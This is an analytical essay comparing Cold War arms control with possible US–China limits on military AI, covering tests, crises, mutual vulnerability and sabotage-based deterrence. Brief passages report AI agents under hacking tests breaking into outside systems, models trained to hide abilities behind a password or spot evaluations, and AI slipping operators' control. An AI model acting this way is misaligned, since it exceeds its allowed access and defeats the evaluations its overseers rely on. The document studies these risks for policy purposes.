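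Exercises show how soldiers use these systems together. Foreign observers have long attended large exercises in Europe, where they can count vehicles and watch units move, but they would not see how a commander treats the software's advice.

War is the most convincing test of a weapon because the enemy is trying to make it fail. Outsiders also get good evidence, since they can examine the wreckage. But by then the weapon is already in use, and no government would stop using it because that use is also a test. A limit on testing would do little to restrain a country at war, or an ally that receives its data.

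Even in peacetime, a limit on tests would probably slow military AI less than it slowed missiles. A missile programme may need years to make 16 launches, whereas a small drone team can make 16 flights in a day and change the software between them. A limit could still cause some delay, because armed forces hesitate to rely on untested software, and a 2023 Pentagon directive called for realistic tests of autonomous weapons before deployment. The delay would be greater for large autonomous ships and aircraft, which are expensive to risk and hard to hide at sea or in the air.

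### Could evaluations serve as declared tests?

Developers often evaluate a model before release with tasks that measure what it can do and how it behaves. Two governments could declare these evaluations and exchange the results, much as the superpowers exchanged flight data. But the superpowers could check that data against their own recordings, whereas an AI evaluation sends out no signal to record. Fujimoto and Benz identify this as a basic difference, because nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves.

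The two sides would have to build the check into the procedure. One possible version has four steps:

1. The owner gives the rival a fingerprint of the model, as in Shavit's scheme for training runs, to fix the version under test.
2. Both sides write test questions, and they choose some at random only after the owner has handed over the fingerprint, so the owner can't train the model on the answers.
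3. A computer that both sides have inspected runs the test and reports only the score.
4. Inspectors later check the fingerprints of a random sample of models in military use.

Baker describes how nuclear inspectors used calibration materials to check that nobody had tampered with their instruments. AI inspectors could borrow this practice too for the third step, by first running the test on a model whose score both sides already know.

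Even a test conducted honestly can give a misleading result. Researchers have trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and some models can recognise that they are being tested. SALT II dealt with deceptive missile tests by limiting how many times a missile could perform the manoeuvre for releasing a warhead, whether or not it released one. A model that hides an ability need not show any comparable outward sign. Each software update also changes the fingerprint and would require a new evaluation, and an army that updates its drones every week would not wait for foreign inspectors.

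Evaluations would therefore be more credible for some promises than for others. If a rule caps a model's skill at cyberattacks, the owner gains by making the model look weaker than it is. If a rule says that decision-support software must not recommend a nuclear strike on a false warning, the owner wants to find any failure too, because its own commanders would rely on the software. Baker's example of a rule about method instead of results would require developers of large models for autonomous weapons to train those models in ways that reduce unintended behaviour. Inspectors could check the training records for compliance if the owner let them see enough.

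The first joint AI tests could use a non-military system, much as American and Soviet scientists set off chemical explosions rather than nuclear ones in Kazakhstan in September 1987. In the list by Khalturin and colleagues, two nine-ton charges measured about magnitude 3.1, while a 20-ton charge that broke through to the surface measured only 2.7. Such experiments showed how far site conditions could distort an estimate of an explosion's size. American and Chinese researchers could separately run the same evaluation on a model that anyone can download, then compare scores. They would have little chance of agreeing about a rival's secret model if they couldn't agree about one that both can examine freely.

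## Did fear of catastrophe bring agreement, and do states fear military AI in the same way?

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. For several days, both governments thought war was possible. Within ten months, they had agreed on a hotline and, with Britain, on a partial ban on nuclear tests. A common explanation is that the crisis frightened them into these agreements. *Ukraine war*, an article by the German broadcaster DW, attributes the hotline to both sides' shock at how close they had come to disaster. If that is right, a bad enough scare might produce an agreement on military AI too.

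### The ten months after Cuba

Both leaders talked as if the crisis had shaken them. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Khrushchev described the two countries as facing each other "each with its finger on the button", and Kennedy called it insane that two men could decide to end civilisation. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that Kennedy came out of the crisis "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known" (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)*, 2016).

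The crisis also showed how slowly the two governments communicated. One of Khrushchev's messages took more than 12 hours to process, according to Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013). Both governments had proposed better communications earlier in 1962, but only within their plans for general disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate the idea from the rest, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). That December, the United States suggested agreeing on such measures one at a time. The two countries signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, and the line opened in August. It carried text instead of speech so that leaders would have time to read and think, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*.

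The test ban was an old proposal too. In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests that would need no inspectors. Khrushchev refused and demanded a complete ban. In July 1963, he accepted a limited one, and negotiators finished the text in ten days, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

Fear seems to have made the governments more ready to take up proposals they already had, but it did less to change what they would accept. Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections two months after the crisis, but by July he was again refusing to allow even one. He still feared exposing Soviet weakness, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position" (quoted in Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

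The superpowers also tested more than 200 weapons between 1961 and 1963, so each may have felt able to stop testing in the atmosphere. Kennedy also worried about more countries getting nuclear weapons, and in March 1963 he said the United States might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. China worried him most, and he told his chief negotiator, Averell Harriman, to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against its nuclear programme. Khrushchev wasn't interested, although Harriman believed he wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. The Soviet government was more concerned about West Germany. Burr and Montford treat these worries as central to both sides' interest in a ban, so some of the fear that led to the treaty had little to do with Cuba.

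### Protest over fallout

From 1953 to 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The American "Bravo" test of 1954, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed health, but its own studies raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance getting into food. In 1959, radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States.

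In ADST's oral history *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty LTBT* (2016), an American diplomat remembers big demonstrations in 1958, especially in England. Governments worried about their image even before that. In 1954, President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that a pause in testing might help because "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

Fear did not always lead the public to favour restraint. In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, a Gallup poll found that Americans approved of testing by two to one. The treaty also weakened the movement that had helped to produce it. Kimball and Boese find that public pressure for a complete ban eased once testing moved underground and the most visible harm was gone. Kennedy had won support for the treaty from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, by promising aggressive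 underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories.

### Crises that brought no treaty

Other Cold War crises did not lead to agreements. The Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948–49 produced no limits on weapons. In the spring of 1960, negotiators were close to a partial test ban when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the talks stalled. Leaders had good reason to fear war in 1961, after Khrushchev threatened it over Berlin in June, but they responded by testing more weapons. Within three months of the threat, the Soviet Union ended the testing pause that had begun in 1958. It then carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, and the United States resumed its own tests.

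One possible reason is that the leaders feared different things. Over Berlin, each government mainly feared what the other intended, and a show of strength seemed a sensible response. In Cuba, the leaders also saw events slipping out of their control, as when a Soviet crew shot down an American plane without Moscow's permission. A hotline can help two governments that fear an accident, but it does little for a government that thinks its rival is planning an attack. This explanation is hard to prove from a handful of crises, but it fits them better than the simpler idea that more fear brings more cooperation.

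The agreements of 1963 did not remove any weapons. Teaching American History's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that neither superpower tried to negotiate a disarmament treaty after the crisis. SALT I came almost ten years later, after the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in missiles. Fear helps explain why Khrushchev accepted a limited test ban in 1963 after refusing one in 1961, but SALT's limits on launchers and missile defences had more to do with parity and satellites.

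### Four fears about AI

Governments that say they are worried about AI may be worried about different things, and only some of those worries give them a reason to cooperate.

| Fear | Example | Who would suffer | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental escalation | Software mistakes an exercise for an attack | Both rivals | Warnings, hotlines and shared rules |
| Loss of human control | An AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it | Both rivals, and perhaps everyone | Shared limits on the most capable systems |
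| Misuse by third parties | A terrorist group uses a model to help make a biological weapon | Any country | Joint efforts to keep such models from them |
| Falling behind | A rival's drones and targeting software win a war | The country that is behind | Faster development |

A government that fears an accident is safer if its rival is careful too. The United States could make its warning software as cautious as it liked and still suffer from a Chinese false alarm. The same is true of a system that escapes control or a model that falls into a terrorist's hands. Falling behind is different because one side's gain is the other's loss. In Lamberth and Scharre's terms, fear of accidents makes a weapon seem more destabilising, and therefore more worth limiting, while fear of falling behind makes it seem more valuable.

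### What Washington and Beijing say they fear

By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At that meeting, Xi said that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account reported in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

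Xi was talking about misuse and loss of control, but China probably also fears falling behind. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the broadcaster VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. If China thinks it is behind, it also has a reason to favour restraint, as the Soviet Union did when it called for a ban on atomic bombs in 1946.

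American officials express all four fears, sometimes in the same interview. On 20 November, Trump said that AI "may be too super" and announced, without giving details, that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He also said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. A day earlier, at the summit in Shenzhen, he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

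Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions. He told CNBC that this had "nothing to do with competition", but also said, "We must stay ahead." He blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead. Misuse by third parties would normally be a reason for the two countries to work together, but Bessent treats it as another reason to race because he blames China's models for it.

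Bessent may be right that human approval would not affect the competition when a government is deciding whether to launch a major operation. Leaders usually spend days on such a decision, so requiring a person's approval puts them at little disadvantage. The disadvantage is much greater when a ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile. The side that waits for a person could lose, and commanders who expect that will want to let the machine fire without approval.

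Decisions about forces and technology are probably better evidence of what governments fear than speeches. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both decisions suggest that Washington most fears falling behind.

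### Normal accidents and the promise of human control

Maas doubts that human control would prevent accidents. He draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Perrow argued that serious failures are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step sets off the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Alarms and backups may not help, because they create new ways for parts to interact.

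The political scientist Scott Sagan, who applied the theory to nuclear weapons, found an example from the Cuban crisis. One night, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for fighter pilots to take off with nuclear-armed missiles. Someone from the command post drove onto the runway with his lights flashing and stopped them.

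Military AI could produce similar chains of events. Suppose software on an American ship misidentifies a group of fishing boats as a drone attack and recommends switching on more radars. Chinese software detects the radars and reports that the ship is preparing to fire, so a Chinese commander moves his missile launchers. The American software then treats the movement as confirmation of an attack. People approve every step, but they rely on what the software shows them and have only minutes to decide.

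The understanding Bessent described applies to "major" military actions, but a normal accident can begin with something as minor as switching on a radar. In 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake even though they had human crews, and the error helped end restraint on bombing cities.

Maas goes somewhat too far when he calls assurances of human control largely inadequate. In Wisconsin, a person was able to stop the planes because he had a few minutes and information that didn't come from the faulty alarm. A rule that gave commanders a minimum time to decide and a second source to check would probably prevent more accidents than one that only required their approval.

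The theory is also hard to test. Nuclear forces have had many false alarms but no accidental nuclear war, which Perrow's supporters can attribute to luck and his critics to safeguards. If accidents are inevitable, two rivals still share an interest in stopping one from becoming a war. To do that, they would need to be able to talk to each other when human control has failed.

### Has AI had its Cuba?

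In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several US government websites, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. Experts had warned about such failures of control for years.

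Governments have responded with modest steps. The US government had already begun to act in the spring, after Anthropic's model Mythos proved able to carry out cyberattacks. A June executive order was meant to give the government more information about models before their release, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Neither step limited what armed forces can do with AI.

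In November, a series of technology failures disrupted more than 18,000 flights in the United States, as well as banks and national security systems. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) cites experts who thought the likely cause was companies rushing to fix software flaws, which AI tools have made easier to find. The top American intelligence official said the failures were separate maintenance problems, not a coordinated attack. The White House replaced its national cyber director within days. Trump announced the joint guardrails the same week, but the timing doesn't show that the failures persuaded him.

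None of these events was much like the Cuban crisis. In 1962, two leaders confronted each other over a danger that both understood, and each could see that the other was in danger too. This year's incidents mostly involved companies, and people still disagree about the cause of the worst disruption. A president who wants to respond can replace an official or pressure a company without negotiating with China.

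Military AI may never have an equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. Liao expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", but a long series of smaller errors might never do that. When an AI-assisted strike hits the wrong building, the cause could be the software, old intelligence or a tired operator, and the army that fired usually holds the records. Hundreds of such strikes, spread over several wars, could kill many people without any single event that leaders feel they have to respond to.

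The protests over fallout suggest that scattered harm can still create political pressure. No single test caused most of the damage, but scientists could measure strontium-90 in milk, and voters were giving that milk to their children. Errors by military AI will mostly kill people in war zones, far from the voters of the country that used it, and outsiders will find the harm harder to measure. Failures of civilian AI are more like fallout because they affect people at home. They could lead to rules for commercial models, which would affect armed forces that use the same models. Or governments might satisfy the public with a promise of human control while they continue to develop military AI, much as nuclear testing continued underground after the 1963 test ban.

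Liao complains that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, and he wants experts to develop them before something terrible happens. The events of 1963 support him. The hotline and the atmospheric test ban had both been proposed before the Cuban missile crisis, so governments could agree on them within months. After a serious accident with military AI, leaders would probably also choose from whatever narrow proposals were ready.

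## Did arms control rest on accepted mutual vulnerability, and could AI rivals accept it?

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, although the fear that followed the Cuban missile crisis had faded within a few. The usual explanation is mutual vulnerability. Each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither could gain much by building more weapons or a partial shield. Some historians reply that American leaders never accepted this vulnerability and used arms control to look for a way out of it. The disagreement matters for AI because AI has no obvious equivalent of nuclear retaliation, and some leaders think they can win the AI contest outright.

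### How vulnerability makes limits attractive

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads, and no leader would risk having 100 land on their cities. If a surprise attack destroys 80 per cent of the victim's warheads, the victim still has 200 to retaliate with. If the attacker doubles its arsenal and destroys 90 per cent, the victim still has 100, so the extra thousand warheads have not made the attacker safe.

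Extra warheads also do less and less for a country that only wants to deter. The Pentagon estimated in 1968 that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry. With 800 warheads, the figures rose only to 39 and 77 per cent.

Missile defences upset this balance. Suppose one country builds a shield that stops 90 per cent of incoming warheads. If the rival attacks first with all 1,000 of its warheads, 100 get through and the shield has failed. But if the shield's owner attacks first, the rival has only 200 warheads left to retaliate with, and 20 get through. The shield helps its owner most if the owner strikes first, so the rival has to treat it as possible preparation for an attack, even if the owner only wants protection.

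The rival can respond to the shield by building more missiles. It now needs 5,000 warheads, rather than 500, to be sure of landing 100 in retaliation. A ceiling of 1,000 warheads is therefore acceptable only if neither side has a shield, which is why a limit on missiles needed a limit on defences too.

### From Glassboro to the ABM Treaty

In December 1966, Robert McNamara told President Johnson why a decision on Nike-X, the proposed American missile defence, could not be delayed. His draft memo, the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), lists a Soviet missile build-up faster than the previous year's intelligence forecast, a Soviet defence system under construction around Moscow, and a Chinese test of a nuclear-armed missile. A month later, McNamara put the question to Johnson in front of the military chiefs and several past and present science advisers,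 including Jerome Wiesner, according to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967). Herbert York, a physicist who attended, later recalled that the scientists all advised against trying to defend the population from a Soviet attack.

Johnson held back from full deployment to try for an agreement first. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, had already heard Western worries about missile defences from the British foreign secretary in London that February. At Glassboro on 23 June, McNamara made the American case to Kosygin over lunch.

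The conversation went badly, partly because Kosygin thought the Americans wanted to limit only defences. Benjamin Read's summary of the talks, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* (probably 1968), records Kosygin asking what mankind could gain from such a deal. McNamara repeated that he meant to limit both offence and defence, and Johnson said so again that afternoon. Kosygin was also "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had pointed out that offensive weapons cost less than defensive ones. McNamara took this to mean that a rival could always overwhelm a country's defences, but Kosygin saw it as a "commercial approach" to a question about people's lives.

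Two days later, Johnson asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet officials. Kosygin answered that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first. That August, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said privately that it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people rather than to Kosygin alone. According to an American record in the National Security Archive, he also indicated that the Soviet government had debated the subject at length, and that diplomats found it hard to answer the technical arguments of those who opposed an agreement, apparently the Soviet military.

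The treaty that followed five years later fits McNamara's argument closely. Each country promised not to build a defence of its whole territory. It could have one site to protect its capital and one to protect a field of missile silos, with 100 interceptors at each. Alexander Haig told Reagan in 1972 that the Soviet Union had 3,700 warheads. Even if all 200 American interceptors had hit their targets, 3,500 Soviet warheads would still have got through. In 1974, the two countries cut the allowance to one site each.

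### Jervis and the nuclear revolution

The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the theory behind mutual vulnerability in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). In earlier wars, an army usually had to beat the enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so victory protected the winner's population. Once both sides have secure nuclear forces, the loser can still destroy the winner. Jervis expected this to make great powers cautious and crises rare, and he thought the details of the nuclear balance would matter much less than leaders believed. In his view, leaders might resent mutual vulnerability, but building more weapons would not end it.

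The Cold War supports part of this. The superpowers never fought each other directly, and America's lead in warheads gave it surprisingly little control over Moscow. A guest on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, similarly argues that although the United States has much stronger conventional forces than Russia today, Russia can limit American pressure by raising the risk of nuclear escalation over things it cares about enough.

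But the superpowers behaved as if the details still mattered. They built tens of thousands of warheads and kept improving their accuracy. Jervis knew this and criticised American nuclear strategy as illogical because of it. His theory can still be sound advice even if leaders ignore it, but it is then a poor guide to what they will agree to.

### Green, Lieber and Press

In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues that American leaders in the 1970s doubted that mutual vulnerability was stable or permanent. They thought the United States could win a competition on weapons quality, where its technology was stronger, but would struggle to compete on numbers, which Congress was reluctant to fund. In his account, they used SALT to cap numbers and shift the competition towards accuracy, MIRVs and submarine tracking.

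Nixon's decision to protect MIRVs while freezing launchers fits Green's argument well. The National Security Archive (2021) also concludes, in the introduction to its documents on the period, that neither superpower wanted to be inferior and that both sought an advantage. Even Paul Doty, a Harvard scientist who supported mutual deterrence and had long discussed arms control with Soviet colleagues, called it an "unpleasant code by which to live" in 1967, though he thought it had worked.

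Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) offers a reason why competing might have made sense. A country protects its missiles by hardening them, as in concrete silos, or by hiding them, as on submarines. Lieber and Press argue that more accurate weapons have undercut hardening and better sensors have undercut hiding. Counterforce means attacking the other side's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. If it can work, deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent", and a state that stops competing may lose its ability to retaliate. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

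Their evidence does not apply equally to every arsenal. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that they give no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. Analysts have also long disagreed about how secure an arsenal has to be. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, describes an optimistic school which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because an attacker can't be sure of destroying all of it. For example, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of success would still run a 5 per cent risk of losing its cities.

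### What if leaders only endured vulnerability?

Green is probably right about motives, at least on the American side. If so, the ABM Treaty needs a more modest explanation than a shared belief in mutual deterrence. Each government was giving up an expensive weapon that might not work, and each could gain by stopping the other's. Both could sign for those reasons while still looking for an advantage elsewhere.

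This version also explains why the treaties left out MIRVs and better guidance. Leaders expected these to help, so they kept them while trading away defences. They returned to defences whenever new technology or a weaker opponent seemed to offer an escape from mutual vulnerability, as Reagan did in 1983 and Bush did when he left the ABM Treaty. The same impulse is visible now in the Golden Dome and in a statement by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, quoted by Perry World House. He said in August 2026 that the United States would focus on limited nuclear options "that advantage us".

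Before rivals can agree on limits, they have to doubt that they can soon escape their own vulnerability, but the nuclear case does not show that they have to approve of it. For AI, that would mean persuading Washington and Beijing that neither can win in a way that makes it safe from the other, which is easier than persuading them to give up trying.

### Why an AI lead has no obvious stopping point

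Nuclear planners can reach a point where more warheads add almost nothing, but AI planners have no comparable point. An air force with 10,000 nuclear warheads would run out of useful targets, while an army with 10,000 autonomous drones could use another 10,000 the next month. Targeting software that can defeat last year's camouflage can also fail against next year's. Because the value of each improvement depends on what the rival has, there may be no level of capability at which either side is safe enough to stop.

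Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026), but he does not say what winning consists of or how a country would know it had won. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control, argue that the United States should go "as quickly as possible" to stay technically superior and able to prevail at each level of a conflict, but they do not say when it would be safe to slow down.

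The contest may also have no fixed end point. A RAND report of July 2026 argues that firms or nations that are slower to reach advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they are better at managing its risks and recovering from its failures. Like Trump's view, this is a forecast, and it concerns scenarios rather than any real race.

AI also doesn't provide an assured way to retaliate. A country that has fallen behind can't credibly threaten the leader with unacceptable damage from its weaker models, because the leader may find and fix the software flaws those models would exploit. It can still make that threat with nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a country behind in AI could probably harden its nuclear systems well enough to keep a second strike. If so, the United States and China already have something like mutual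 vulnerability in AI, based on their nuclear forces.

Mutual vulnerability based on nuclear weapons would fail if AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, disable nuclear command systems or guide a much better missile shield. Lieber and Press's argument about sensors makes this worth worrying about, particularly for China, which has fewer missile submarines than the United States. But a safe first strike would require finding nearly all of an arsenal on the same day, and an American president would have to trust software that had never faced a real nuclear war to do it.

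### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed deterring rivals with the threat of sabotage instead of retaliation. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning systems far better than people at almost every mental task. They argue that a state would act if a rival got close to building one, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and the threat would discourage each side from rushing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear term mutual assured destruction (MAD).

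Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. Starting with the milder steps would give the rival a chance to stop before anyone fired a missile. The main purpose would be to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers.

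The name suggests a closer resemblance to nuclear deterrence than the proposal has:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that seems close to giving its owner dominance |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's country | Delays or wrecks the project |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | Data centres and the models in them |
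| What protection does to stability | Protecting missiles helps | Protecting data centres hurts |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept much of this. They say MAIM is a form of pre-emption, so it does not need a force that can survive an attack and strike back. They also intend it to last only some years, until states can build a system with better verification.

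The last row of the table points to a problem for MAIM. The ABM Treaty kept cities exposed, and under MAIM governments would similarly be expected not to protect their AI projects too well. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But a laboratory also needs good security to keep its models away from criminals and terrorists, and much of that security would keep out a rival's saboteurs.

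### Can a rival see the project in time?

A state can't deter a project it doesn't know about. Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers) that a government might miss a real advance until its rival is dominant, or mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance and attack it. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might spread training over many sites or put it underground.

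Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's large projects are hard to hide and that most laboratories have weak security, so capable states can spy on them. They accept that poor visibility could lead to an early or mistaken attack, but argue that this danger comes from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that transparency measures would reduce it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of such systems, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this last step is circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage if a rival crosses a red line, but they can't make that threat credibly if they need inspections to tell whether the line has been crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer only part of this objection. They suggest that spying could provide enough information to start with, but spies would have to distinguish automated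 research from ordinary software work that uses much the same people and chips.

### Where is the red line?

A nuclear explosion leaves no doubt that an attack has begun, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually. A rival could move towards full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. MIRI also thinks a recursion is about the latest point at which anyone could respond, and some forecasters think a recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks.

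Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. Their example is that American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. This example is weaker than they suggest, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. It also concerns an attack on another country, whereas companies do AI research at home and for profit, and would not expect to be bombed for it.

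MIRI would set the limit earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to monitor, and a government would have more time to respond. But the limit would also stop a great deal of harmless AI.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney think the sabotage could itself be deterred. If the United States might answer a serious cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China could decide that living with American dominance is safer than attacking an American data centre. Sabotage might also achieve too little to be worth the risk. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium plant, probably reached only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. A developer whose training run goes wrong can restart from a saved copy. In the war games MIRI describes, the two sides often sabotaged each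 other and kept developing AI, but more slowly.

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raise another objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a commentary on the original paper. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that gives in and halts its programme loses about as much as one that carries on and is attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

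Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could help even then. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend money on protection, which would reveal its intentions. Rivals could also steer it towards safer methods by aiming their threats at the most dangerous ones. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress for a while but not halt it permanently. It also warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

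MAIM therefore seems to describe plausibly what frightened governments might do, but to be a poor replacement for the secure second strike. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds something similar in a simple game between the United States and China. As a pair, they would do best by cooperating, but when they play only once, each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does.

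### When both sides expect to win

Sabotage aside, a government's interest in a limit depends on how likely it thinks it is to win and how dangerous it thinks the race is. A small model shows how the two interact. Suppose a limit that both sides obey is worth 0 to each. If both race, the winner gets +10 and the loser −10, unless the race ends in a catastrophe worth −100 to both, which happens with probability *q*. A side that puts its chance of winning at *p* values the race at

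(1 − *q*) × [10*p* − 10(1 − *p*)] − 100*q*.

If *p* is 80 per cent, this comes to 6 − 106*q*, which is positive when *q* is below about 5.7 per cent. A government that believed the risk of catastrophe was 3 per cent would expect to gain 2.8 points, so it would refuse the limit.

Both governments can believe this at once, although their chances of winning can't add up to 160 per cent. If they are evenly matched, each should expect to lose 3 points on average. More generally, one side's gains cancel the other's losses, so any risk of catastrophe means the two together should expect to lose by racing. They race anyway because each expects to win.

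Mutual vulnerability removes the need to settle who is right. When both sides have a secure second strike, the country with more weapons is only slightly better off, so the prize for winning an arms race shrinks. The table shows how high the risk of catastrophe must be before a government prefers the limit, first with the original prize and then with a prize of +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

| Own estimate of winning | Winning is worth 10 | Winning is worth 1 |
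|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

With the smaller prize, even a government certain of winning should prefer the limit once the risk passes 1 per cent. In a nuclear war, retaliation would bring *q* close to 100 per cent, and a government's estimate of its chance of winning would hardly matter.

The model assumes that both sides obey the limit. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines why a country might break it. Its two countries start level and have the same information, so neither is overconfident. Suppose one country speeds up secretly and its cautious rival's chance of winning falls from 50 to 20 per cent. If winning is worth 20 points more than losing, cheating brings an expected gain of 6 points (0.3 × 20). If the expected loss from the extra danger is less than 6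 points, each country races whatever the other does. If it is more, mutual caution becomes stable, provided each trusts the other to be cautious too.

Raising the stakes makes a limit more attractive but also increases the gain from cheating on it. Suppose a government thinks losing would be as bad as the catastrophe, at −100. Even with an 80 per cent chance of winning and no risk of catastrophe, it should value the race at −12 and want a limit. But the gap between winning and losing is now 110 points, so secret cheating is worth 33 points. A government that believes "whoever wins AI wins" might therefore strongly want a limit but have good reason not to trust one, unless it could detect cheating early.

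### What evidence could play the part of retaliation?

No test can establish the true value of *q* for AI, but in this model, leaders who believe it is above 9.1 per cent would not find the race worthwhile, however confident they were of winning. The most useful evidence would be experiments that researchers in both countries could repeat, showing that more capable systems escape their operators' control even when the operators are careful. But an American official who thinks only a careless Chinese laboratory would lose control could see the same evidence as a reason to build such systems first.

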